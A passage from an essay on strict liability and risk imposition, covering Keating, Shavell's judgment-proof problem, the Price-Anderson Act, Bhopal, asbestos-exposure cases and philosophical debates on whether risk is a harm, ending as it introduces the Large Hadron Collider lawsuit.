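The hiker's excuse does not apply as easily to a business, because she would have died outside, while a blasting firm could usually go into another line of work.

### Keating on who profits

Gregory Keating argues that those who gain from a risky activity should bear the cost of its accidents, and that it is unfair to leave that cost with strangers. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) observes that judges often give this reason, while most scholars had ignored it in favour of deterrence and insurance. He cites a study of product liability cases which found that judges mentioned fairness more often than efficiency, although they found it harder to explain why a result was fair.

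One of Keating's examples is *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, in which a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship flooded a drydock. Keating thinks the Coast Guard should pay for the damage because it benefits from letting sailors go ashore, and drunkenness is a predictable result.

Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, departs from Fletcher by asking who actually gets hurt. If 10,000 careful drivers endanger one another equally, and a single accident each year does $500,000 of harm, they share the risk fairly but one person bears the whole loss. If each driver contributed $50, they would share the loss as well. Keating therefore sees reciprocity of risk as a second-best test, to use when insurance can't spread the cost. Among drivers, compulsory insurance that pays whoever is injured may spread the cost more cheaply than lawsuits.

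Strangers are different because they don't share equally in the benefit. Keating uses petrol tankers as an example. Most people will never want to send thousands of gallons of petrol down a highway, but they benefit from a society where somebody can. He would permit such a risk only if potential victims, as a group, are better off in the long run than they would be under a ban. Even then, he would require the tanker's operator to compensate the few people who are burned, because they have still lost far more than everyone else. Keating describes this payment as a condition for carrying on the activity legitimately. Without it, he thinks, victims would also have to live knowing that the community will use up their lives and property whenever that is convenient.

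This account of strict liability seems better than Fletcher's in at least one respect, because it explains why the law imposes liability only after an accident. The unfairness Keating cares most about is the uneven distribution of harm. But his account would justify much more strict liability than American courts accept, as he recognises. It also depends on money being able to repair the harm, a qualification he repeats several times.

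### Consent and incentives

Some people object that payment can't replace consent. Nozick's argument about prices shows why, even when the victim loses no money. The blasting firm saves $50,000 by skipping the last precaution, which leaves its neighbour with an expected loss of $10,000. If the firm needed her consent, they might agree on any price between $10,000 and $50,000. Under strict liability it pays only for actual damage, which averages $10,000, so it keeps the whole $40,000 gain. She can't bargain for a share, or refuse because she loves the house and would not risk it at any price.

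Nozick also noted that a system that permits boundary crossings in return for compensation uses people as means to other people's ends. A neighbour might accept the cheque and still feel that the firm had treated her house as something it could buy without asking. The usual reply is that a right to refuse would give every neighbour a veto over every activity, so nobody could drive, build or light a fire. That is a good reason not to require individual consent to ordinary risks, but it doesn't show that payment is morally equivalent to consent.

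Many economists reject the debate about what the payer owes. Keating's *Negligent Wrongs* describes their view of negligence law as openly consequentialist, in that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, damages matter because they change behaviour. A fine of the same size, paid to the government, would give a blaster the same incentive, and the neighbour could buy her own insurance.

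Suppose the ship in *Vincent* was worth only $300, and staying would do $500 of damage to the dock. An owner who did not have to pay for the damage would stay and save his ship, leaving the two parties together $200 worse off than if he had let the ship go. An owner who had to pay would let it go. This argument for liability is that it makes the owner treat the dock as if it were his own, and it doesn't depend on whether he wronged anybody.

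Keating objects that this misses why people sue. The dock owners wanted payment for their dock and weren't trying to improve future sea captains' decisions. He concedes, though, that critics of the economic view have been better at finding fault with it than at explaining what careful people owe one another. The consequentialist can also reply that the law's purpose need not be the plaintiff's motive.

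### When payment is impossible

These views mostly agree when blasting cracks a wall, because the blaster can pay for the damage, but they disagree about a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay or nobody to receive the money.

If payment is a debt that follows a justified act, as in Feinberg's cabin case, being unable to pay does not make the act wrong. Something other than payment has to justify the act, such as the hiker's need, and the same is true of imposing a catastrophic risk. For Keating, payment is a condition of acting at all, and someone who cannot pay does not meet it. But he asks for compensation only so far as possible, so it is unclear whether he would ban the activity or accept less than full payment. Nozick, by contrast, wrote that if acts were allowed provided compensation is paid, those causing injuries that no one could compensate would in effect be "unallowed". Fletcher's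 theory leaves a gap here, because the victims have lost their equal security and cannot receive compensation in its place, yet he did not think the loss entitled them to stop the activity.

For a consequentialist, whether a risk is permissible does not depend directly on whether payment is possible. But if payment is impossible, liability provides no incentive to reduce the risk, so the law would need another one, such as a charge or a safety rule that applies before the accident.

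A hypothetical factory makes a medicine that saves five lives a year. Each year the factory also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in a town of 20,000 people, an average of two deaths a year. If the accident happens, no one with a claim will survive.

One answer is to prohibit the factory because it can't meet the condition of paying. But money never really compensates a dead person, so the same argument might also justify banning driving. Somebody who wants to ban the factory but not cars needs to find another difference between them. Drivers mostly endanger one another, and a driver's victim usually leaves a family whom the driver can pay. Nozick's market in compensation rights could also cover a road death, because the buyer of the victim's right would still be alive to collect. Neither kind of payment is possible if the accident kills everyone concerned. But banning the factory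 would also lead to five deaths a year among patients, who would have no claim against anybody.

Another answer is collective consent. The town could vote, much as Parliament can authorise dangerous works in England. If 10,000 adults voted for the factory and 5,000 against, the majority would have accepted the risk, but the minority would still have it imposed on them. Children could not vote, and people outside the town might be in danger too. Requiring unanimity would protect the minority, but it would again give each person a veto. The legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the same freedom in return. This argument is hard to extend to the factory, because the townspeople have no use for a freedom to endanger 20,000 people.

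The factory could also pay the residents in advance. At $10 million per life, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death comes to $1,000 per person per year, or $20 million per year for the town. Residents would then receive the money while they are alive. But those who would never have accepted the risk for $1,000 are in the same position as the neighbour who did not want to gamble with her house.

The remaining answer is to permit the factory because it saves five people a year and kills two on average. A consequentialist might accept that reasoning. For Keating, the answer would depend on where the five patients live. If they all live in the town, the people at risk are better off with the factory, but if they live elsewhere, the town bears a risk that benefits only outsiders. Either way, somebody has to estimate the probability of disaster before the factory opens, which strict liability was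 supposed to make unnecessary. If the true probability is 1 in 2,000, the factory kills an average of ten people a year, and by the same reasoning it should be forbidden.

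## Nuclear power and Bhopal: harm greater than the defendant can pay

The blasting firm that endangered a dam was judgment-proof, because its assets were worth far less than the damage it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a firm treats a liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets.

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $1 million a year, just as if the accident would do $1 billion of damage. In symbols, a firm with assets $y$, facing a probability $p$ of causing a loss $L$, counts its expected cost as

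$$p \times \min(L, y) \quad \text{instead of} \quad p \times L.$$

The firm will therefore neglect worthwhile precautions, as the blasting firm did. It will also keep the plant open for a profit of $3 million a year, even though the expected harm is more than three times as large.

Shavell found that a firm unable to pay for all the harm it might cause takes less care under strict liability than under negligence, which is a problem for anyone who recommends strict liability for catastrophes. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and a measure costing $1.5 million a year would halve that chance. The measure prevents $10 million of expected damage. Under strict liability, it reduces the firm's own expected payment only from $2 million to $1 million, so the firm does without it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the measure owes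 nothing even if the accident happens, so the measure saves it the whole $2 million and is worth buying. This advantage depends on the court noticing when a firm has left the measure out, and a firm with few enough assets will be careless under either rule.

Insurance could cover the harm the firm cannot pay for, but the firm has little reason to buy it. Full cover would cost at least $10 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the firm would not otherwise bear. A government can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that either rule can keep out firms with few assets whose activities are worth having. Compulsory insurance also improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is, because otherwise an insured firm has less reason to prevent accidents.

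This assumes that somebody will sell the insurance, but in the 1950s no insurer would sell enough to cover a nuclear reactor.

### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power was a government monopoly until 1954, when Congress opened it to private companies. The companies were confident that no disaster would happen but could not rule one out, and the possible damages were far larger than they and their insurers could cover. Executives told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they would pull out unless it limited their liability. Francis McCune of General Electric said he would have to recommend stopping the company's work on the Dresden power station.

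Shavell's theory seems to predict the opposite. One of his examples is an electric utility that builds a reactor because it can't lose more than its $100 million of assets. But shareholders may refuse to risk a whole company for a small part of its business, and reactors were a small part of General Electric's. In 1975 makers of pumps and valves gave Congress the same reason. The executives also had an obvious motive to exaggerate their reluctance.

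Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act required reactor owners to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was about $60 million at the time. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped the combined liability of everyone involved in an accident, including suppliers, at $560 million.

Reactor owners have since replaced the government as the main source of money for large reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers for an accident at one reactor:

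| Source of the money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | | $500 million |
| Payments by all large reactors | 95 × $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge on those payments | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

The first three rows come to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap. The owners pay the $158 million only after an accident that does more than $500 million of damage, and they don't set it aside beforehand. They pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so paying in full could take over six years. Every year they also pay the premium on the first $500 million, which averaged about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In 2024 Congress extended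 the system by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims to claim by requiring everyone the act protects to give up their main legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In such cases, a company can no longer argue that it took reasonable care, or that the victim was careless or accepted the risk. Congress chose this approach over imposing strict liability directly because it interfered less with state law. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, compares this arrangement to strict liability, because victims have to prove only that the accident happened to them and what it cost. She proposes a similar combination of no-fault liability and layered insurance for AI.

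The waiver applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not qualify. That accident remains the largest test of the system. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in all, well within the first layer.

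Investors still care about liability for reactors. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, July 2026), an extract from a Financial Times report, described a dispute over small reactors planned for Tennessee and Alabama. Japan had agreed to help fund the reactors, but its state-backed lenders feared having to pay for a meltdown. American officials had assured the lenders that they would not have to, but only verbally.

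### The neighbours' challenge

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two planned power stations in the Carolinas sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. Duke Power was building the stations on either side of Charlotte, and about 1.5 million people lived within 50 miles of each.

Much of the evidence was about probability. A government study had put the chance of an average core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Henry Kendall, a physicist who testified for the neighbours, pointed out that the 100 reactors the country expected to have would run for 4,000 reactor-years over 40 years, which gives about one chance in five of a melt. He thought the true risk was roughly ten times higher. The worst accident in the study would do $14 billion of damage, 25 times the cap, but its estimated chance was one in a billion per reactor-year.

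In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), District Judge McMillan declined to choose between the experts, writing, "The court is not a bookie." He needed only to find that the danger was real and of a kind that a prudent business insures against. He thought a responsible government would not place that danger on bystanders.

McMillan struck the cap down because he found no rational connection between the amount victims could recover and what they might lose. He also thought a low ceiling would encourage companies to be careless. The law limited what airlines owed their passengers too, but passengers can choose not to fly, while the neighbour of a reactor "has no option at all". He gave the waiver of defences almost no weight, because North Carolina already followed *Rylands* and would surely apply it to reactors. Nuclear power was supposed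 to benefit the whole country, yet the people near an accident would bear its cost. He suggested that all the power companies could share that cost instead, or that the Treasury could pay it.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It allowed the neighbours to sue before any accident because the stations would heat nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal operation. Three justices thought the case should not have been in federal court. On the cap, Chief Justice Burger asked only whether Congress had acted irrationally, and he decided it had not. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and he found ample evidence that they would not do so without a limit. He accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but he thought an accident costing more than $560 million was extremely unlikely, and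 Congress had promised to do whatever was necessary if one happened.

Burger rejected the argument that the cap would encourage carelessness. He reasoned that the cap left the licensing rules untouched, and that a utility that wrecked its own reactor might go bankrupt anyway. McMillan had conceded the risk of bankruptcy but still thought the cap weakened the incentive to take care. Shavell's model supports McMillan in principle, because bankruptcy, though a large penalty for the company, is the same whether the accident does $1 billion of damage to the neighbours or $14 billion.

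Burger was more persuasive about what the neighbours received in exchange. An expert had testified that Duke Power, one of the largest utilities in the country, would become insolvent after paying about $200 million. Under unlimited liability, the neighbours could have sued for all their losses, but they would have had to rush to court before the company's money ran out. The act guaranteed a larger sum and a fair way of dividing it. It also removed the defences that *Rylands* allows for natural disasters and the acts of strangers, which were among the causes the neighbours feared.

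They also argued that if nobody would have built the stations without the cap, the act had created the danger, and compensating people for only part of it was a poor exchange. Burger answered in a footnote that they had never had a right "to be free of nuclear power". Before the act they had only a right to sue for harm once it happened, and Congress could replace that right with a reasonable substitute.

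The common law usually treats people exposed to a danger this way, but here the court also let Congress limit what they could recover afterwards.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the act call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to pay for all the harm from the worst accidents they might cause. People who live near reactors provide part of that subsidy. They can't insure their homes against a nuclear accident, because American property insurance excludes it, and they would depend on Congress to compensate them for losses above the cap.

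The damage from a nuclear accident could far exceed the limit on liability. Media reports put the damage from the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. For reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts, the limit is still the original $560 million, which hasn't been adjusted for inflation in nearly 70 years. The owner's insurance covers at most $74 million of that, and taxpayers cover the rest.

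The subsidy's value is much harder to estimate because it depends on the chance of an accident. Suppose a single reactor could do $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion of it above the cap. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in a million per year, the cap saves the owner about $74,000 a year, which is small compared with the insurance premium. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the cap saves $3.7 million a year, more than three times the premium.

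Supporters reply that without the cap there would be neither a nuclear industry nor a fund for its victims. The point about the fund is a good one, because a cap doesn't reduce what victims can collect from a defendant that would run out of money before reaching it, as Duke Power would have. But victims did lose the chance to pursue a rich supplier such as General Electric for the remainder.

The point about the industry is a weaker answer to the neighbours, who would not need a fund if there were no reactors. It justifies the cap only if nuclear power benefits the country enough to be worth the risk. That may well be true, but then it seems the country as a whole should guarantee the payment, as McMillan suggested. Congress has promised to act after a disaster, but has not said how much it would pay or where the money would come from.

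### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India. The reaction sent a cloud of poisonous gas over the crowded neighbourhoods nearby. Officials later recorded more than 5,000 deaths and over half a million injuries, and some estimates of the death toll exceed 15,000. Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the factory.

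India's Parliament made the government the victims' sole legal representative, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York. In 1986 an American judge sent the case to India, as the company had asked. The government then claimed about $3.3 billion in a Bhopal court. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a disgruntled worker. Under *Rylands*, a company that proved such sabotage might escape liability.

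A second leak led the Supreme Court of India to adopt a stricter rule. On 4 December 1985, oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, escaped from a factory in Delhi owned by a company called Shriram. M. C. Mehta, a lawyer, had already asked the court to have the factory moved out of its crowded neighbourhood. In *M. C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1986), Chief Justice Bhagwati declared that India need not follow *Rylands*, a rule from nineteenth-century England. Under the new rule, which Indian lawyers call absolute liability, a company in a hazardous industry must compensate everyone its accidents harm, and none of the *Rylands* exceptions applies. The rule also covers the factory's own workers, so Mrs Read, the inspector injured in the English munitions factory, would have won under it.

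Bhagwati reasoned that society lets a company run a hazardous business for profit on condition that the company absorbs the cost of any accident. He added that only the company has the resources to discover the dangers and guard against them. Gregory Keating later defended much the same condition on grounds of fairness.

Bhagwati then went further than Keating by tying damages to the size of the company. The larger and more prosperous the company, the more it must pay, so that the payment deters it. If a firm worth $100 million and a firm worth $10 billion each do $1 million of harm, ordinary compensatory damages are $1 million for each, but under Bhagwati's rule the richer firm owes more. In Shavell's model this is a mistake, because a firm that can pay for all the harm it does already has the right incentive. A firm with few assets has too weak an incentive, and a rule based on size doesn't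 make it pay more. The rule might even encourage a large company to put its most dangerous plant into a small subsidiary, unless courts treat the whole group as one enterprise.

The court awarded nothing against Shriram itself and left the victims to sue in lower courts.

### What the victims received

Absolute liability came close to deciding the Bhopal case. In 1988 the High Court of Madhya Pradesh, Bhopal's state, relied on Bhagwati's rule when it ordered Union Carbide to make an interim payment of 2.5 billion rupees, then about $190 million. The company appealed. In February 1989, before any trial on liability, the government and the company settled all the claims for $470 million, with the Supreme Court's approval.

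That was about a seventh of what the government had sought. Officials eventually approved more than 570,000 claims, so the settlement came to roughly $800 per claim before interest. Most of the injured received around 50,000 rupees, in two instalments years apart. The victims had never agreed to the risk, and the government settled on their behalf without consulting them.

Union Carbide was not judgment-proof, at least against the sum India had claimed. In 1986 it had promised the Bhopal court to keep $3 billion of assets available to meet a judgment. The victims received too little because they were poor and needed money quickly, while the company could afford to litigate for years in two countries. The Supreme Court gave the victims' urgent need for relief as its main reason for approving the settlement. A solvent defendant can therefore avoid paying much of the cost of a disaster.

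The court upheld the settlement in 1991 and said the Indian government should make up any shortfall. In 2010 the government asked for more than $1 billion extra from Union Carbide and its successors, because the settlement was based on about 3,000 deaths and far fewer injuries than officials later recorded. Five judges refused the request in March 2023. They held that only fraud could justify reopening the settlement, and nobody had alleged fraud. They also criticised the government for never buying the insurance for victims that the court had told it to provide in 1991.

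### Who bears the cost

In the $10 billion accident at the start of this section, absolute liability lets the victims claim the full amount, but the firm is worth only $1 billion, so at least $9 billion of their losses would go unpaid. If the plant were a large American reactor, the victims could collect all $10 billion. The site's insurers would pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor.

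The owner of the reactor that caused the accident would pay $100 million for it, the same amount owed for each of the 94 uninvolved reactors. The owner would also lose the plant, but would bear only about 1% of the harm to the neighbours through the shared payments. Price-Anderson therefore makes the nuclear industry pay for its accidents up to the cap, but makes the company that imposed the risk pay rather little. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap. Absolute liability in principle puts the whole cost on the company that imposed the risk, but provides no money if that company can't pay, and Bhopal's victims had trouble collecting even from a company that could.

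In 2010 India's own Parliament capped what the operator of a nuclear reactor could owe at 15 billion rupees, about $330 million at the time, rather than rely on absolute liability. Like Congress, it seems to have concluded that companies and their suppliers would not build reactors if they had to pay for all the harm an accident caused. Under either system, the regulator that licenses the plant is responsible for preventing the harm that a company will never pay for, and has to decide how high a risk of an accident to allow.

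## Asbestos exposure and the Large Hadron Collider: suing before any harm

From 1985 to 1988, Michael Buckley repaired pipes in the steam tunnels of Grand Central Terminal in New York. For about an hour each working day, he stripped off old insulation containing asbestos, which can cause cancer. Fans blew the dust around, and the pipefitters came out so white that people called them "the snowmen of Grand Central". Their employer, the Metro-North railroad, knew about the asbestos by 1986 but did not tell them until August 1987.

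Buckley had no symptoms when he sued as a test plaintiff for up to 140 workers. One of his experts thought the exposure had added 1% to 5% to his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease, and the other thought 1% to 3%. If all 140 workers faced an added risk of 1% to 5%, between one and seven of them would eventually die from the exposure. Buckley wanted damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of extra medical checks, which came to $34,200 ($950 a year for 36 years).

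Metro-North admitted negligence, so the main issue was whether it was liable for merely endangering a worker. Strict liability would not have helped Buckley, because it also requires an injury.

### Fear and medical checks

Buckley lost on both claims in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). He had sued under a federal statute that makes railroads pay for negligent "injury" to their workers. An earlier decision allowed workers to recover for distress alone if the railroad's negligence had caused them a "physical impact" or put them at immediate risk of physical harm. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, held that contact with dust that might cause a disease much later was not a physical impact. The cases that the earlier decision relied on involved sudden dangers, such as car crashes and near misses by trains. Most courts had refused to compensate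 healthy people for fear of disease.

Breyer also doubted that judges and juries could tell real distress from exaggeration. Buckley had kept smoking and stayed in his job, although he could have transferred. Breyer wondered how anyone could decide what reaction is reasonable when a person's risk of dying from cancer rises from, say, 23% to 28%. By one estimate, 21 million Americans had worked around asbestos, and he feared that paying people who were frightened would leave less for people who later fell ill.

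That fear is realistic when the defendant's money is limited. Suppose an employer with $100 million has exposed 10,000 workers to asbestos, and 100 of them will develop cancer and lose $1 million each. The employer has just enough to pay those 100. If it first pays every worker $5,000 for distress, it will have only $50 million left when the cancers appear.

Breyer was more cautious about the medical checks. He rejected only an unrestricted right to a lump sum, partly because doctors disagree about which checks are useful and insurers or other employers' schemes might pay for some of them. He also pointed out that people injured by asbestos were settling with one group of manufacturers for about $12,500 on average, roughly a third of what Buckley wanted for checks alone.

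Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that Buckley should get nothing for distress, because he had produced no objective evidence that it was severe. But she thought the medical bills were an injury, since he would not have needed the extra checks if the railroad had been careful. She would have followed a test from the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court. Under that test, a plaintiff has to show significant exposure to a hazardous substance through the defendant's negligence, a significantly higher risk of serious disease, a need for checks that a doctor would not otherwise prescribe, and a real benefit from early detection.

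Ginsburg seems right to separate the claim for medical tests from the claim for fear, because a doctor can say which tests a patient needs and what they cost, while a jury can't easily decide how much money to award for fear.

Several state courts had already accepted claims for medical checks. In Jackson Township, New Jersey, toxic chemicals from the municipal landfill reached the well water of 339 residents. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), the New Jersey Supreme Court restored their $8,204,500 award for medical surveillance, about $24,000 per resident. A lower appeals court had struck it out because nobody could say that the pollution had made cancer sufficiently probable. The residents had to show only that their exposure made the checks sensible, not that they would probably become ill.

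The same judges allowed the residents to recover the cost of cancer screening but refused to compensate them for their added risk of disease. In a later case on the same subject, the New Jersey Supreme Court (1989) described that risk as "unquantified."

Courts in Utah, California and Arizona also allowed claims for medical checks, and usually preferred a court-supervised fund to cash. Other courts refused, and the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Norfolk v. Ayers* lists a 2001 Alabama decision that relied on *Buckley* to reject such a claim. Even where courts allow these claims, they help only with dangers that a doctor can detect early, so they would not protect a blaster's neighbour from a future explosion.

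### Rothwell and the meaning of damage

The House of Lords considered a slightly stronger claim in 2007, in four test cases that lawyers usually call *Rothwell*. Employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed pleural plaques. Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)* describes these as local thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The plaques are a sign of exposure, but they normally cause no symptoms and do not turn into anything worse.

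The workers argued that the plaques, the risk of future disease and their anxiety about it together amounted to an injury, even if none of them was enough alone. The New Law Journal's *Pleural plaques* (2008) calls this the "aggregation theory". The judges unanimously rejected it, reasoning that nought plus nought is nought. Lord Hoffmann took damage to mean being worse off, and thought a man with harmless plaques was physically no worse off than before.

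The Scottish Parliament disagreed and in 2009 passed an act that made pleural plaques an injury people could sue for. Insurers challenged the act, but the UK Supreme Court upheld it in *AXA General Insurance Limited and others v The Lord Advocate and others* (2011). The act still requires a physical change in the body, so it does not help a worker who has only an increased risk.

English law also compensates some people who feel well. Johnson Matthey, a company that makes catalytic converters, negligently exposed workers to platinum salts, and some became sensitised to them. They had no symptoms, but they could not safely keep working with platinum and had to take worse-paid jobs or leave. 12KBW's *Dryden and ors v Johnson Matthey* (2018) explains that the UK Supreme Court held that a symptomless bodily change is an injury if it causes a real loss. The platinum workers had already lost pay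 or their jobs, unlike most of the *Rothwell* workers, who might never suffer a loss.

Judges have thus found ways to compensate people for some consequences of being in danger, such as medical bills and lost wages, but have mostly refused to compensate them for the danger itself. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022) think this is inconsistent, because negligence law imposes a duty not to create unreasonable risks but gives nobody a claim for the risk alone. As the law stood, Buckley could not even have obtained an order to stop the exposure while he still worked in the tunnels. Adar and Perry would let people sue as soon as someone exposes them to an unreasonable risk, and would allow injunctions, punitive damages and damages based on the size of the risk.

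Their proposal covers only unreasonable risks, so it would have helped Buckley but not the neighbours of a careful blaster. Scheuerman (2012), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, opposes all claims for exposure to risk alone, arguing that such exposure leaves nobody worse off and that neither fairness nor efficiency justifies compensating people for it. She notes that American courts are so divided over these suits that plaintiffs look for a court likely to rule in their favour.

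### Is risk a harm?

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth has plausibly wronged Adam, but it is much less clear whether she has harmed him, because he is in the same state as if she had taken a taxi.

The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to risk is a harm. According to an essay in the student journal Lex Loci (2013), she holds that a harm is a setback to a legitimate interest, and that people have a legitimate interest in not being in danger, whatever happens afterwards. This fits how people behave, since they pay for safer cars and some won't live beside a chemical plant even for a lower rent. But they may want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. Once the danger has passed, it is hard to say what Adam has lost.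 Compensating people for risk could also count the same loss twice. If a blast wrecks a neighbour's $1 million house, most people would say that the neighbour is owed $1 million, without a further $10,000 for the 1% chance that it would happen.

Stephen Perry's main objection concerns what a risk is. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, explain it with a game of Russian roulette. A player points a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at someone and pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. The one-in-six chance of death we would give comes from grouping this trigger pull with others like it. If we group it only with pulls in which the bullet was in the same chamber, none of them kills anyone, and the chance was zero.

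According to Perry, no fact about the world determines which grouping is right. We use the narrowest group for which we have data, so the size of a risk depends on how much we know. He finds it odd that a harm should depend on our knowledge. A broken leg stays broken whatever we learn about it. Heidi Hurd makes a closely related objection to George Fletcher when she argues that, in a deterministic world, a bullet that missed was always going to miss.

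Finkelstein replies that Perry's argument works only if we already assume that bad outcomes are the only harms. That is a fair point about his use of determinism, but she still has to explain which of a person's interests is harmed when the danger exists only relative to what people know. Adler's *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) also rejects risk in the statistical sense as a basis for liability, at least if liability requires harm.

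John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on a person can harm her by reducing her autonomy, meaning her ability to direct her own life by choosing among acceptable options. If somebody hides a trap in a field, a walker who misses it has still lost the option of crossing that part of the field safely. On his view, she is worse off even if she never learns about the trap. A danger to the whole Earth would be an extreme case, because it would leave nobody with a safe option. But many risks don't affect anything a person would have done. If the walker was always going to take the same path, it is not obvious that closing off another one made her life worse. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, groups the appeal to autonomy with other attempts to explain what is wrong with risk by treating it as harmful.

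Handfield and Pisciotta think we can object to the risk without showing that it is a harm. The roulette player wronged his victim because of what he had reason to believe when he pulled the trigger, and finding out later where the bullet was does not change that. This position seems the most convincing because it lets us accept Perry's point that risk is not a harm without concluding that people may create it freely. It leaves open what, if anything, they should pay.

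### Paying for the risk instead of the accident

The philosopher David McCarthy holds that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, and that anyone who infringes it owes compensation. Someone who exposes another person to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 therefore owes $10 immediately, whether or not the loss happens. Handfield and Pisciotta call this the Direct Payment rule.

McCarthy also allows a second way to pay, the Natural Lottery rule, under which the risk-taker promises to cover the whole loss if it happens. As in the earlier reply to Hurd, a reliable promise works like a free insurance policy. On this interpretation, then, existing law already compensates everyone whom a liable person endangers.

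Handfield and Pisciotta add a Hybrid rule, under which everyone who imposes a risk contributes its expected cost, but only people who suffer harm receive the money. To compare the rules, suppose 100 careful firms each do one blasting job with a 1% chance of wrecking a neighbour's $1 million house, and exactly one house is wrecked.

| Rule | Firm that has the accident pays | Each other firm pays | Neighbour with the wrecked house gets | Each other neighbour gets |
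|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability (Natural Lottery) | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Direct Payment | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Hybrid | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | $0 |

The firms pay $1 million in total under each of the last three rules. Under strict liability, one firm pays it all, although the other 99 took the same risk. McCarthy's approach appeals to people who think luck should not determine what someone owes. But Direct Payment leaves one neighbour $990,000 short unless she has spent her $10,000 on insurance. The Hybrid rule avoids this, though it needs a fund with reserves because the number of accidents varies. If the jobs are independent, there is about a 37% chance of no accident and a 26% chance of two or more.

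Charging for risk also helps when nobody can prove who caused an injury. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a chemical that raises their chance of a certain cancer from 10% to 15%. About 150 will become ill, 50 of them because of the factory. Each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the factory was responsible, which falls short of the more-probable-than-not standard, so in principle the factory pays none of them. Under another of McCarthy's rules, Risk Proportionality, it would pay each patient a third of their loss, and its total payments would match the losses it caused.

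The risk of death is another reason to compensate people before they are harmed. McCarthy imagines that scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor, Jones, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If the law waits to see whether she gets cancer, and she does, no sum will make up for the illness. But she might have accepted the risk beforehand for a price, and the scientists could pay her that price while she is well enough to enjoy it.

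The promise under the Natural Lottery rule offsets the risk only to the extent that the firm can pay. If a firm can pay $200,000 of a $1 million loss, its promise offsets a fifth of the risk, and each neighbour is still $8,000 worse off on average. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, the promise would be worth nothing. Direct Payment would at least take money from the risk-taker while there was someone to receive it. Gabriel Weil has a similar aim in proposing to charge AI developers for extinction risk through damages in smaller cases.

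This advantage depends on somebody estimating the risk before anything happens. Handfield and Pisciotta admit that this information is often extremely hard to get, while the Natural Lottery rule requires knowing only who was hurt and who caused the harm. If a firm's estimated risk of causing a $1 billion disaster is one in a million, it owes $1,000. If the true chance is one in a thousand, it should have paid $1 million.

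The theory also has to specify which risks count, because everyone endangers everyone else a little. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest treating careful people as if they imposed no risk. That keeps the theory close to negligence law, but it would also exempt someone who uses explosives carefully. Applying the theory to abnormally dangerous activities would require a different baseline, such as Fletcher's ordinary risks that people impose on one another.

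### The lawsuit against the end of the world

The alternative to charging for a risk is to ask a court to stop it. In 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, an $8 billion particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to switch it on, and the two men feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

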